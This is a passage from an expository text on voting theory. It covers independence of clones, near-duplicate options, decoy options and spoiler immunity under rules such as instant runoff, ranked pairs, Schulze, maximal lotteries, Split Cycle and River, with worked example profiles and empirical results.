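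1. Build the tree. Every voter ranks a1 and a2 next to each other, so they form a pair. Ten voters rank the pair above d and d above e, and two have the reverse order, so these three branches meet at a Q-node. Together they form a family. The family, b and c contain no further clone set, so they meet at a P-node, the root of the tree.
2. At the root, hold a vote among the three branches. The family gets 5 votes, b gets 4 and c gets 3, so the count moves into the family.
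3. At the Q-node, compare only the first two branches. The pair beats d by 10 to 2, so the count moves to the pair. (If the rule had picked d, the count would have moved to e at the far end, because any two branches in the line have the same margin. After a tie it would have followed every branch.)
4. Inside the pair, a2 beats a1 by 9 to 3 and wins the election.

The winner, a2, has no first places on the full ballot. Instant runoff on its own elects a1 here, but it also elects a2 when combined with the same procedure.

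The procedure changes nothing if the ballots contain no clone sets or if the rule is already composition-consistent. It keeps some desirable properties of the original rule, such as treating voters equally and electing a Condorcet winner. The time to build the tree grows in proportion to the number of voters and the cube of the number of options. After that, the rule handles at most as many options at once as the largest P-node has branches, or two if there is no P-node. This helps with rules that are slow on long ballots, such as the original ranked pairs, because adding a hundred copies need not make the count much harder.

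Berker and colleagues prove that no such repair exists for rules that return full rankings and treat all voters alike, though they note that an odd number of voters avoids the problem. Suppose again that one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a. Such a rule must treat each pair of options as tied. If a and b form a group, the ranking b, a, c must be among the tied results. But if b and c form a group, a must come first or last, which rules out b, a, c.

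### Tideman's objection

Tideman objected to searching for clones first because a tiny change in the ballots can switch the method of counting. His objection applies to this procedure too. He described each election by the share of voters who hold each possible ranking. These shares can vary smoothly, and a voting rule divides their possible combinations into regions with different winners. If a rule first tests for clones, the regions have "ragged edges" where the ballots stop passing the test. He took this as evidence that the two stages don't belong together.

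Berker and colleagues give an example that shows the damage, though they use it to make a point about monotonicity:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | a1, a2, a3, b |
| 4 | a3, a1, a2, b |
| 2 | a2, a3, a1, b |
| 3 | b, a1, a2, a3 |

With plurality as the underlying rule, the procedure groups the three versions of a, and the group beats b by 8 votes to 3. Within the group, a1 wins with 5 votes, against 4 for a3 and 2 for a2. Now one of b's three supporters moves a1 to first place, above b. That ballot ranks b between a1 and the other two versions, so no clone sets remain and the procedure falls back on plurality. Option a3 then wins with 4 votes to a1's 3, so a1 loses because a voter raised it.

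Berker and colleagues respond by weakening the requirement, and show that the procedure preserves monotonicity as long as the change in a ballot leaves the clone sets intact. To justify this, they treat clone sets as facts about the options, which a realistic change of opinion wouldn't disturb. This is hard to accept for human voters, and someone who wants the test to fail can separate two clones on purpose. Berker and colleagues themselves expect exact clone sets mainly where the options or the voters are software.

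The objection applies to searching for clones, and some rules are composition-consistent without a search. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaker is one of them, so adding the search never changes its result, and a single ballot can't switch the count from one method to another. The sudden change is worst for a rule such as plurality, which has no other protection against clones when the search fails.

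### Options that decide whether to stand

In the cases so far, someone outside the race decides which copies to enter. In models of strategic candidacy, each option is a player that chooses whether to enter. For a draft or a piece of software, the player would be whoever submits it.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton began this line of work in 2001. They call a rule candidate-stable if no candidate can gain by withdrawing when all the others stand. Berker and colleagues report their finding that the only candidate-stable rule is dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything, under two conditions. The rule must elect an option that all voters rank first, and candidates may have any preferences over one another, except that each likes itself best.

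Berker and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that each candidate wants the winner to be as close to itself as possible. The distance between two options is one less than the size of the smallest group that contains both and that no voter splits. In the four-option profile, a1 and a2 are at distance 1. The only unsplit group containing both a2 and b is the full set of four, so their distance is 3. Under plurality, b wins if all four stand, so a2 does better to withdraw and let a1 win.

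Under a rule that is independent of clones, standing is a dominant strategy, meaning that a candidate never gets a worse result by standing than by withdrawing, whatever the others do. Suppose w would win if candidate x withdrew, and let K be the smallest group of clones that contains both. If x stands, independence of clones ensures that a member of K still wins. No member of K is further from x than w is, so x does no worse by standing.

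The guarantee depends on candidates caring about how close they are to each other in voters' rankings. Two extremists from opposite ends of politics may form a clone set because every voter ranks them in the last two places, yet neither would be glad to see the other win. A party with a fixed campaign budget may also have good reasons to field only one candidate.

Candidates also need to believe the guarantee. Under a demanding test that the economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017, a choice is obviously dominant if, from the moment of choosing, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. A person can then see that the choice is right without working out what everyone else might do.

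Instant runoff fails this test. If a1 stands and b withdraws, c wins with 7 of the 12 votes, the worst outcome for a1. If a1 withdraws and the others stand, a2 wins, a much better outcome for a1. The comparison is unfair because it assumes different behaviour by b in the two cases, but a nervous candidate may well reason this way.

Under a composition-consistent rule, voters can rank everyone before the organiser asks which candidates are standing. The organiser then works down the tree, asking candidates only when the count reaches their branching point. The organiser first asks b and c, then holds the vote among A and whichever of b and c are standing. The organiser asks a1 and a2 only if A wins. At that point, a2 winning is both the worst outcome a1 can get by standing and the best it can get by withdrawing, so standing is now obviously dominant. Berker and colleagues prove this for every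 neutral rule that the organiser runs through the tree.

Candidates can also easily check the organiser's promise. The organiser in effect tells each candidate that, if they stand, the winner will come from the smallest clone set they belong to. The candidate can compare this with the result without trusting the rest of the count. However, candidates must decide whether to stand after the ballots are in, and the arrangement still depends on exact clone sets.

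"Obvious independence of clones" comes from the 2022 paper by Berker and colleagues, which defined it by the observer test described earlier. In 2025 they wrote that this definition is the same as composition consistency. Their theorems contradict this, since instant runoff passes the 2022 test but fails composition consistency. The 2025 result also concerns a different question, whether a candidate can safely decide to stand.

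### Maximal lotteries

A rule can also respond to majority cycles by giving several options a chance. Maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984, assigns each option a probability and then draws the winner. It chooses the probabilities so that the drawn option has an average majority margin of at least zero against every option on the ballot. If p(x) is the probability of x and M(x, y) is its margin over y, then for every y

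the sum over all x of p(x) × M(x, y) ≥ 0.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and it is unique if the number of voters is odd. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1.

With a2, b and c on the ballot, a2 beats b by 4, b beats c by 6 and c beats a2 by 2. The lottery gives a2 a probability of 1/2, b 1/6 and c 1/3. Its average margin against b, for instance, is 1/2 × 4 − 1/3 × 6 = 0. If the author adds a1, these probabilities don't change and a1 gets zero probability, because a2 beats it. When three versions of a text beat one another in an even cycle, as in the earlier example with 90 voters, each gets a third of the family's probability. In that example, plan b, which minimax elected, gets zero probability.

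A lottery rule is composition-consistent if each clone's probability of winning equals its group's probability multiplied by the clone's own probability in a vote within the group. Electing a randomly drawn voter's favourite fails this condition. When a1 is also on the ballot, a1 wins with probability 3/12 and a2 with probability 2/12, although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1. The method is still independent of clones, because the clones' combined probability stays at 5/12 however many there are.

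*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) re-examines a theorem that Brandl and Brandt published with Hans Georg Seedig in 2016. The theorem shows that maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies composition consistency, population consistency and some mild background assumptions. Population consistency means that if two separate groups of voters would both accept the same lottery, the merged group must accept it too. The original proof worked with shares of the electorate rather than individual voters. The new proof covers elections with a finite number of voters and needs a weaker assumption about how outcomes respond when one group vastly outnumbers another.

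The paper also shows that, under the same background assumptions, no rule that simply returns a set of winners can be both independent of clones and population-consistent. If an organisation adopts a clone-proof rule of this kind, an option may be among the winners in each of two districts but not when they vote together. Maximal lotteries, which draws the winner at random, avoids this, but in the example it elects b one time in six, although eight of the twelve voters prefer a2 to b. Many organisations would find that harder to defend than an occasional inconsistency between district and combined results.

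The theorem also requires an unlimited supply of possible options. Brandl and Brandt report that other rules can meet the same conditions when the supply is fixed at any number from four up. An unlimited supply is an artificial assumption for people standing for office, but a natural one for texts that a generator can keep varying. It is not known whether the theorem holds without the assumption that copying the whole electorate leaves the result unchanged.

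## Near-duplicates that are not exact clones

Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze guarantee protection only against exact clones, so the guarantee no longer applies if even one voter ranks another option between two copies. Delemazure studies how much protection remains when only a few voters separate the copies. His proofs are mostly discouraging, but the same rules do fairly well on real votes.

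### Two measures of nearness

Delemazure uses two measures of how far a pair of options is from being clones. The deletion measure, α, is the smallest share of voters whose removal would leave the two options next to each other on every remaining ballot. The swap measure, β, is the average number of options ranked between the two on each ballot, which equals the average number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to bring the pair together. Both measures are 0 for exact clones. With three options on the ballot, they are always equal, because at most one option can be ranked between the other two.

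His example with ten voters and 100 options shows how far they can diverge:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | a2, a1, a3, …, a100 |
| 4 | a1, a2, a3, …, a100 |
| 1 | a1, a3, a100, …, a2 |

Only the last voter separates a1 from a2, so their deletion measure is 0.1. But that voter puts all 98 other options between them, so their swap measure is 9.8. Four voters separate a1 from a3, each by a single option, so both measures are 0.4. This makes a1 closer to a2 by deletion but much closer to a3 by swaps. The deletion measure doesn't account for how many options a voter puts between the pair, but when the swap measure does, a single ballot can outweigh the other nine.

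A baseline makes the values of α and β in real data easier to interpret. With m options, m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs are adjacent on each ballot, so the average of α over all pairs is (m − 2)/m in any profile. A similar count gives an average of (m − 2)/3 for β. With four options, some pair must be adjacent on at least half the ballots, even if no two options have anything in common. With 100 options, the average pair is adjacent on only 2% of ballots.

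### One dissenting voter

The obvious way to extend independence of clones is to apply its two conditions to every pair whose α is below some small threshold. Delemazure proves that no threshold above zero works for a rule that follows the majority when only two options are left. His proof needs three options and 2k + 1 voters:

| Voters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | a | b | c |
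| k | c | b | a |
| 1 | a | c | b |

Every voter ranks b and c together, so they are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so α for that pair is 1/(2k + 1), which falls below any threshold if k is large enough. Now suppose that a rule meets the extended conditions, and consider each possible winner:

- If b wins, c must win once b leaves, because they are clones. But a beats c by k + 1 votes to k.
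- If c wins, b must win once c leaves. But a beats b by k + 1 to k.
- If a wins, b must win once a leaves, because they are near-duplicates. But c beats b by k + 1 to k.

So no winner is acceptable. With k = 500, one voter in 1,001 is enough to produce the contradiction.

The result is less alarming if we read the example in reverse. With only b and c on the ballot, b loses by one vote. Someone then enters a, which nearly everyone ranks next to b, and a beats both. The extended condition forbids this, although an author who slightly improves a losing draft and then wins a very close vote has done nothing wrong. Delemazure also suspects that the condition is too strong, and he tries a weaker one, which requires only that at least one of the two near-duplicates could be removed without changing whether one of the pair wins or whether any outside option wins.

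### Four options under ranked pairs and Schulze

Even the weaker condition fails once there are four options. The profile that Delemazure uses for ranked pairs and Schulze has 2k + 26 voters. Here it is with k = 637, which makes 1,300:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 644 | d, a, b, c |
| 637 | c, a, b, d |
| 10 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 3 | c, a, d, b |
| 4 | d, c, a, b |

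Only the groups of ten and three voters separate a from b, so the two are clones for 99% of the electorate. Options c and d tie head to head. Ranked pairs, which locks in majority preferences from the largest margin down, treats the other comparisons as follows:

| Margin | Majority preference | All four options | Without b | Without a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | a over b | locked in | absent | absent |
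| 12 | b over c | locked in | absent | locked in |
| 8 | c over a | skipped | locked in | absent |
| 4 | a over d | locked in | locked in | absent |
| 2 | d over b | locked in | absent | locked in |
| | Winner | a | c | d |

One of the near-duplicates wins when both are on the ballot, but if either is removed, the other loses. The Schulze method, which compares the strongest paths between options, elects the same three winners. With all four options, the path from a to c through b has strength 12, while the direct path from c to a has strength 8. The path from a to d has strength 4, and the strongest path back has strength 2.

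Increasing k brings α arbitrarily close to zero and changes only the margin of a over b. The profile is also a counterexample to the weaker condition for every positive β, because each of the 13 dissenters ranks only one option between a and b.

Instant runoff needs a different profile. With k = 100 it has 405 voters, four of whom rank another option between a and b. Options a and b have 102 first places each, c has 101 and d has 100, so d drops out first and a eventually wins. If either a or b is removed, two of its supporters move to d, their second choice. Option d then has 102 first places, so c drops out instead, and d wins the last round by 203 to 202.

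### A decoy that is almost a clone

For a generator, the important part of the ranked pairs example is what b does for a. Without b, c beats a by 654 votes to 646 and wins. Adding b makes a win, although a still loses to c head to head. Option d plays no part in this, as a smaller constructed example shows:

| Voters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | a | b | c |
| 47 | c | a | b |
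| 5 | b | c | a |

If only a and c are on the ballot, c wins by 52 to 48. With b added, a beats b by 95 to 5, b beats c by 53 to 47, and c still beats a by 52 to 48. Ranked pairs and Schulze both disregard c's majority over a, because it is the smallest of the three, and elect a. Instant runoff resists this decoy and elects c, since b drops out first and its five ballots go to c.

Suppose c beats a by a margin of L, and s voters rank b above c and c above a, while nobody has the reverse order. The margin of b over c is then 2s − L. Ranked pairs considers this margin before that of c over a if 2s − L exceeds L, or equivalently if s exceeds L. In the example L is 4, so five such voters were just enough. A generator would therefore look for a version of a with a concession that wins over a few of c's supporters and that everyone else mildly dislikes. The generator needs fewer such supporters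 when c's lead over a is smaller.

### How close the vote has to be

These examples all had to be close elections. Suppose that x is a near-duplicate of y and that d voters separate them. If we move only x on those d ballots, placing it next to y, the two options become exact clones, so under a clone-proof rule x has no effect on whether its side wins. Removing x gives the same ballots whether or not we moved it first. Adding x to the original vote can therefore change which side wins only if the position of x on those d ballots decides the election.

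The margins of x and y against any other option differ by at most 2d votes, since each dissenter can shift the difference by at most 2. So if a Condorcet winner beats every rival by more than 2d votes, adding a near-duplicate of any option can't change which side wins under ranked pairs or Schulze. A lead of more than 51 to 49 is enough when 1% of voters separate the pair, and more than 74 to 26 when 24% do. These thresholds assume the worst case, in which all the dissenters push the same way, but they show that the protection weakens gradually as more voters separate the pair.

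Plurality and Borda offer nothing similar, because exact clones can already change their results.

### Where the weaker condition holds

Ranked pairs and Schulze always meet the weaker condition when there are three options and a single winner, however many voters separate the pair. If there is no majority cycle, the Condorcet winner still wins after a losing member of the pair is removed. If there is a cycle, suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and the pair is a and b. When c wins, removing b means c still wins because it beats a. When a or b wins, removing a means b wins because it beats c.

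With three options, instant runoff meets the condition as long as at most a third of the voters separate the pair. The only difficult case is when the outside option is eliminated first. It then has fewer than a third of the first places, and Delemazure shows that at least one member of the pair must beat it head to head, so the other can be removed safely. There are counterexamples when more than a third of the voters separate the pair.

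When there is a Condorcet winner, every rule that always elects it meets the weaker condition, however many options there are. Two near-duplicates can't both be the Condorcet winner, so at least one can be removed without changing the result. Delemazure extends this to Smith sets of up to three options when the number of voters is odd, for rules that always elect a member of the Smith set and ignore options outside it. Ranked pairs and Schulze both qualify.

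These results offer less protection than they appear to. The last one also covers Copeland and Kemeny, neither of which is independent of exact clones. The 100-voter example above also meets the weaker condition, because b beats c if a leaves, so the pair can lose one member and still win. Yet adding b made c lose. The weaker condition rules out cases in which each of two similar options would win alone but both lose together. It doesn't stop a generator from entering a decoy that changes the winner.

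How often elections have a Condorcet winner depends on what people are voting on. Delemazure notes that most votes with a large electorate have one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports one in 86% of a broad collection of elections, but in only 37% of those that rank cities. Results from large public elections may therefore be a poor guide to votes on texts.

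Large numbers of options could make small Smith sets rare. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture with Many Alternatives*, consider a fixed, odd number of voters who rank options at random. As the number of options grows, the probability that the Smith set contains all of them approaches 1. For five voters and n options, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), and the chance of a Smith set of exactly three in proportion to n^(−2). With eight times as many options, the first chance falls to about a quarter and the second to about a sixty-fourth. Real voters don't rank at random and will tend to keep variants of one text together, so the actual decline may be much slower. But the result for small Smith sets is least likely to help when a small panel ranks a huge pool of generated texts.

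### Near-duplicates in recorded votes

Delemazure looked for clones and near-duplicates in three collections of rankings:

| Votes | Profiles | Voters in each | Options in each | Profiles with exact clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish local elections | 1,070 | 43 to 2,905 | 3 to 14 | none |
| Figure skating | 48 | 7 to 9 judges | 14 to 30 | 46% |
| Statements in small groups | 2,581 | 5 | 4 | 36.5% |

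Scottish council elections contain no exact clones, even though parties often nominate several people for the same multi-seat ward. On average, 24% of voters separate the closest pair of candidates in an election. Among pairs that at most a fifth of voters separate, 99.4% are from the same party. For the closest pair from different parties, the average is 45%. These figures cover only voters who ranked every candidate. Such voters were a minority in many wards and may follow party lists more or less closely than others.

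The statements come from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which groups of five ranked four statements that a language model had drafted from their own opinions. Random rankings would produce exact clones in 17.3% of such groups, less than half the actual share. Much of the actual share is due to the small size of the groups. A voter who ranks four options at random puts any given pair next to each other half the time, so all five voters do so with probability 1/32, and there are six pairs. With 20 such voters, the chance of any exact clones would be below one in 100,000. The rest of the actual share probably reflects real agreement, since Delemazure notes that many groups ranked the statements in nearly the same order.

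Options that look alike to an outsider can be far from clones. *Discovering Consistent Subelections* (Janeczko, Lang et al., 2024) examined 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The closest pair was the egg and the cucumber roll, the only two vegetarian kinds, which 38.5% of people ranked next to each other. The average across all pairs of ten options is 20%. In a 2017 poll on the French presidential election, the closest pair was Nathalie Arthaud and Philippe Poutou, both from the far left. Of the respondents, 46.7% ranked them next to each other, so even these two were not clones for more than half.

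### How the rules performed

Delemazure then removed one option at a time and checked whether the winner changed as the stronger condition requires. The next table gives the share of pairs that met the condition. He captions these as the shares that break it, but that must be a slip, because instant runoff and ranked pairs score 100% on exact clones, where they cannot break it. "Near-duplicates" here are pairs separated by at least one voter but no more than a fifth of voters.

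| Votes and pairs | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, exact clones | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Statements, near-duplicates | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
| Statements, all pairs | 62% | 62% | 54% | 48% |
| Scottish elections, near-duplicates | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Scottish elections, all pairs | 76% | 78% | 72% | 66% |
| Figure skating, near-duplicates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

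We can learn little about the rules from figure skating, because most competitions had a clear winner who would still have won if any other competitor had been removed. In the groups of five, two options are near-duplicates if exactly one person ranks another option between them. Ranked pairs fails in 17% of cases with these near-duplicates, compared with zero for exact clones, and Borda's failure rate rises from 9% to 29%. The three-option proof showed that some of these failures are unavoidable, because sometimes one near-duplicate beats the outside option and the other doesn't.

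Delemazure questions the practical relevance of independence of clones, because exact clones don't occur in large political elections and the proofs don't extend to near-duplicates. But he also concludes that the rules that satisfy it do better on real near-duplicates, and that they do better the closer the pair is to being clones. The argument about close votes explains this, because when few voters separate a pair, few elections are close enough for those voters to decide.

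The second conclusion seems the better guide to ordinary votes. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) likewise finds that hardly any reasonable rule can avoid spoilers (losing options whose removal changes who wins) entirely, but that some rules have far more of them than others. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) reports that instant runoff almost always avoided the spoiler effect in American political elections. A rule that fails on 6% of near-duplicates is clearly better than one that fails on 16%, even if neither is perfect.

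It is less clear that independence of clones is the reason. Ranked pairs also beats Borda on pairs of all kinds, by 8 percentage points in the statement data and 6 in Scotland. The lead grows to 12 and 10 points for near-duplicates, which suggests that resistance to clones also helps. But the comparison covers only four rules and leaves out Copeland, which elects Condorcet winners without being clone-proof, and minimax, which resists clones only when they come in pairs. Testing those two would help separate the effect of clone-proofness from the general advantages of using whole rankings.

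The weaker condition barely distinguished the four rules, which all met it for at least 90% of all pairs in every collection. In the statement data, instant runoff failed it for 5% of the pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3% of the pairs that all five separated. When every voter separates two options, one of them is often near the bottom of every ballot and can be removed without changing the result. Delemazure concludes that the condition may be too weak to mean much in practice.

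The rates in the table come from collections with no options designed to exploit the gap. Scottish parties had no reason to look for a decoy that a few dozen particular voters would rank on the other side of a rival, and the language model wrote its statements to find common ground. If 17% of one-dissenter pairs fail under ranked pairs when nobody is trying to cause a failure, someone who could predict five people's rankings probably wouldn't have to test many variants to find one that fails, though the failure would not always help their side. In a large electorate with a clear winner, the search would be much harder and might be hopeless.

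Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule for four or more options can meet even the weaker condition for some positive α or β. He suggests looking at rules that pick the winner at random, and requiring only that removing a near-duplicate change each option's chances by a limited amount. Electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter already meets a requirement of this kind. If x is removed, its first places go to y except on the ballots that separate the two, so an outside option's chance of winning rises by at most α. But under this rule, an option with 5% support wins one time in twenty.

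### Finding near-duplicates on the ballots

An organiser can easily measure α for two options by counting the ballots on which they are not neighbours. Larger groups are almost as easy to find. Any group that some voters rank together appears as an unbroken run on at least one ballot, so a computer can list every run of the required length and count the ballots that contain each. According to Janeczko and colleagues, this takes a few seconds for a few hundred voters and a few hundred options.

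The search becomes hard if every voter must rank the group's members close together but may put a few outsiders among them. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, define such a group of b options by requiring that all its members fit within a stretch of at most b + q places in each voter's ranking. They prove that finding a group of a given size is NP-complete, but they also give a fast method for small q. It picks one voter and guesses which members of the group that voter ranks highest and lowest. The options between those two include at most q outsiders. If another voter spreads the remaining options too widely, the highest or lowest of them in that voter's ranking must be an outsider, so the method tries removing each in turn. With 100 options, this takes at most 3,200 guesses for q = 3 and at most about 2.2 billion for q = 20.

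This definition is also fragile because it depends only on the most extreme ballot. In the earlier example with 100 options, the one voter who put a2 last would prevent any search with a small q from grouping a1 with a2. A voter could do the same on purpose to hide a pair of copies.

Sorting all the options into families is harder than finding one family. If families have at most two options, a standard matching method works quickly, whether the organiser requires enough voters to rank each pair together or every voter to rank it nearly together. With families of three, both versions are NP-complete. The first remains hard for certain elections with as few as 14 voters, and the second for certain elections with as few as 17. If the same voters must recognise every family, the problem is hard even for pairs, although a panel of five is small enough to check every subset of voters. Faliszewski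 and colleagues expect that in practice people will use heuristics or general optimisation software.

Under approval voting, two options are perfect clones if exactly the same voters approve them, and a computer can quickly sort options into families of such clones. Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, show that this sorting becomes NP-complete in general once two members of a family may differ on even a single voter. Looking for near-clones can also produce false matches. In a city vote on a hundred projects, two unpopular projects may look nearly identical because almost nobody approved either one, even if no voter approved both. Delemazure and colleagues suggest comparing only options whose number of approvals falls within a chosen range.

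## Added options that are not copies

Clone-proof rules make no promise about a new option that voters don't keep next to an existing one. Suppose 100 voters choose between a and b, and 65 of them prefer b. A generator that wants a to win then enters a third option, c:

| Voters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | a | c | b |
| 33 | b | a | c |
| 32 | c | b | a |

Nobody has changed their mind about a and b, so b still beats a by 65 to 35. But c beats b by 67 to 33, and a beats c by 68 to 32. Ranked pairs locks in these two larger majorities first, then skips b over a because it would create a cycle, so a wins. Schulze also elects a, because the path from a to b through c has a strength of 34, the smaller of its two margins, while the path from b to a has a strength of 30.

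No two of these options are clones. Even in the closest pair, a and c, 32 voters rank b between the two, so c is hardly a near-duplicate of a. Instant runoff happens to resist this addition because c is eliminated first and its 32 ballots go to b.

### How large a majority can fall

If a majority prefers b to a, then a can still win under ranked pairs or Schulze only if a chain of majorities leads from a to b, each at least as large as the majority for b over a. The chain and that majority form a cycle in which no step is weaker than b over a.

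This limits what added options can do. A voter's ranking never runs in a circle, so every voter disagrees with at least one step of any cycle. In a cycle of k options, each voter therefore agrees with at most k − 1 of the k steps. Averaged over the steps, the share of voters who agree is at most (k − 1)/k, and the weakest step can't be above the average. If a share q of the voters prefer b to a, then

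q ≤ (k − 1)/k, which is the same as k ≥ 1/(1 − q).

| Majority for b over a | Smallest possible cycle | Options to add if only a and b are on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 8 |
| 99% | 100 | 98 |

A single added option can't overturn a majority of more than two-thirds, so the 65 votes in the example are close to the limit. With a majority of exactly 80%, 90% or 99%, all the steps in the smallest cycle tie, and option a needs one more option to win outright. No number of added options can overturn a unanimous preference.

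### What the voters have to think

A language model can write eight extra drafts in minutes, so requiring that many is a weak defence. Finding drafts that voters rank in the necessary way is much harder. In the three-option example, every voter disagrees with exactly one step of the cycle, and this is nearly unavoidable. If the weakest step has 65% support, at most 35% of voters disagree with any step, so the three shares add up to at most 105%. Since everyone disagrees with at least one step, at most 5% of voters can disagree with two. At least 95% must therefore hold one of the three rankings in the table, out of six possible rankings.

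A majority is easier to overturn when it is smaller or the cycle is longer. To overturn a 55% majority with one added option, the generator needs only 65% of voters to hold those three rankings. With two added options, it can overturn a 65% majority if at least 60% of voters each disagree with just one step of the cycle.

Preferences of this kind arise most naturally when the options divide something among the voters. Suppose ten equal groups share a budget under plan b. A generator writes a second plan that takes €9 from each member of one group and gives €1 to each member of the other nine, so 90% of voters prefer it to b. The generator then makes eight more such changes, each at a different group's expense. One group never pays and ends up with €9 more per person than under b. Members of the other nine groups gain €8 and pay €9, which leaves them €1 worse off. So 90% of voters prefer b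 to the final plan, although 90% supported every change. With all ten plans on the ballot, the ten majorities tie at 90%, which is the limit in the table.

Voters who judge drafts by a shared standard, such as clarity, are much less likely to form such a cycle, and they can't form one if their views lie on a single line. Suppose the only question is how much to spend on a park, and each voter likes an amount less the further it is above or below their ideal. The amount the middle voter prefers then beats every other amount head-to-head. This is Duncan Black's median voter theorem, which *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) counts among the foundations of the field. Under a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, an added amount can win only by beating all the others, so adding one that loses can't change the winner.

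With three options, a majority cycle cannot occur if there is an option that no voter ranks last. The example doesn't meet this condition, because each option is ranked last by about a third of the voters. A generator facing voters whose views fall along a line would therefore try to add a second issue, for instance by combining an amount for the park with a site that divides the supporters of the leading amount.

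### Whether the result is a fault

Holliday and Pacuit defend electing the counterpart of a in a cycle of the same shape. Every option loses to another, but a suffers the smallest defeat. They accept that b would be the right winner if c had never entered, but they think the majorities involving c give the voters a reason to judge a and b differently. Electing b from all three would still let a losing option's presence change the winner, because c would win if a left the ballot. Arrow's story about a dead candidate raises the same difficulty.

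The argument for a is less convincing when someone has searched hundreds of possible proposals for one that completes a cycle. The rankings are still sincere, but that person chose c to get the result they wanted. A voting rule can't adjust for this, because the ballots are the same whether c came from such a search or from a voter who thought it was a good idea.

### Split Cycle and immunity to spoilers

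Holliday and Pacuit therefore propose a narrower criterion, immunity to spoilers. If an option wins before a newcomer enters and beats that newcomer head to head, it must still be among the winners afterward, unless the newcomer wins.

Instant runoff fails this test in a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Of 100 voters, 37 rank the candidates Republican, Democrat, Progressive; 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican; and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. Without the Republican, the Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34. With all three running, the Democrat has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, and the Progressive beats the Republican by 63 to 37. Adding the Republican changes the winner, even though the Democrat would beat the Republican head-to-head by 63 to 37. The Democrat and the Progressive are clones here,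 because every voter ranks them next to each other. One of them wins either way, so the result doesn't violate independence of clones.

Ranked pairs is vulnerable too, even to an addition that everyone considers worse than an existing option. Here x′ is a clumsier version of x, and all 100 voters rank it below x:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | z, x, x′, y |
| 35 | x, x′, y, z |
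| 17 | y, z, x, x′ |
| 8 | y, x, z, x′ |

Without x′, the majorities form a cycle in which x beats y by 50 votes, y beats z by 20 and z beats x by 14. Ranked pairs skips z over x, the smallest majority, and elects x. With x′ on the ballot, it also locks in x′ over y, by 50, and z over x′, by 30. This puts z above y, so the rule has to skip y over z. It can then lock in z over x, and z wins. The eight voters in the last row are the only ones who rank z between x and x′. Otherwise the two would be clones, and adding x′ couldn't have made z win.

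Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, Split Cycle, meets the condition. It works in three steps:

1. In every majority cycle, find the majority preference with the smallest margin.
2. After checking all the cycles, discard every preference found in this way. Those that remain count as defeats.
3. Elect every option without a defeat.

At least one option is always undefeated. If every option were defeated, following the defeats backwards would eventually lead round a cycle. But the rule discards the weakest preference in every cycle, so no cycle of defeats can remain.

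The same steps show why the original winner stays among the winners. A new option can create cycles but can't break existing ones, so the rule still discards every preference against the original winner that it discarded before. The newcomer doesn't defeat the original winner either, because it loses to that winner head to head. Holliday and Pacuit call this property stability for winners. It is stronger because it holds even if the newcomer also wins.

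In the election with x and x′, Split Cycle would elect x alone if x′ were absent. When x′ is present, the cycle of x, y and z makes the rule discard z's win over x, and the cycle of x′, y and z makes it discard y's win over z. x and z are then both undefeated, so they tie. A random draw would give z a 50% chance of winning, up from zero. A runoff with the same voters would elect z by 57 to 43, so the generator would still get its intended winner.

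Holliday and Pacuit accept such ties to guarantee stability for winners. They prefer a guarantee to evidence that failures are rare, because nobody knows how likely different profiles are. They simulated elections with six or seven options and 55 or 101 voters who ranked at random. Ranked pairs violated stability for winners in about 85% of the elections where it picked fewer winners than Split Cycle. Split Cycle's ties become more common as the number of options grows. With very many voters, again ranking at random, it elects an average of 1.08 options from seven, 1.42 from 20 and 1.62 from 30.

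In the election with 35, 33 and 32 voters, b still loses under Split Cycle. The weakest step in the election's only cycle is b over a, so the rule discards that preference and elects a. This doesn't violate immunity to spoilers because c, the added option, beats b.

Berker and colleagues note that neither immunity to spoilers nor independence of clones implies the other. Minimax is immune to spoilers but fails independence of clones, while ranked pairs and Schulze satisfy independence of clones but are not immune to spoilers.

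### River and plainly worse options

An option is Pareto-dominated if every voter ranks it below the same other option, as they rank x′ below x. In *The River Method*, Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) point out that anyone can easily create one by copying an option and making the copy worse in every respect. They want the result to stay unchanged when such an option is added, a requirement they call independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all fail this requirement.

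The River rule works like ranked pairs, except that it also skips a preference if the losing option already has a locked-in defeat. As in ranked pairs, the winner is the only option without a defeat.

In the election with x and x′, River first locks in x over x′ and x over y. It skips x′ over y and z over x′ because y and x′ each already have a locked-in defeat. It then locks in y over z and skips z over x because that would complete a cycle. So x wins alone, as it does without x′.

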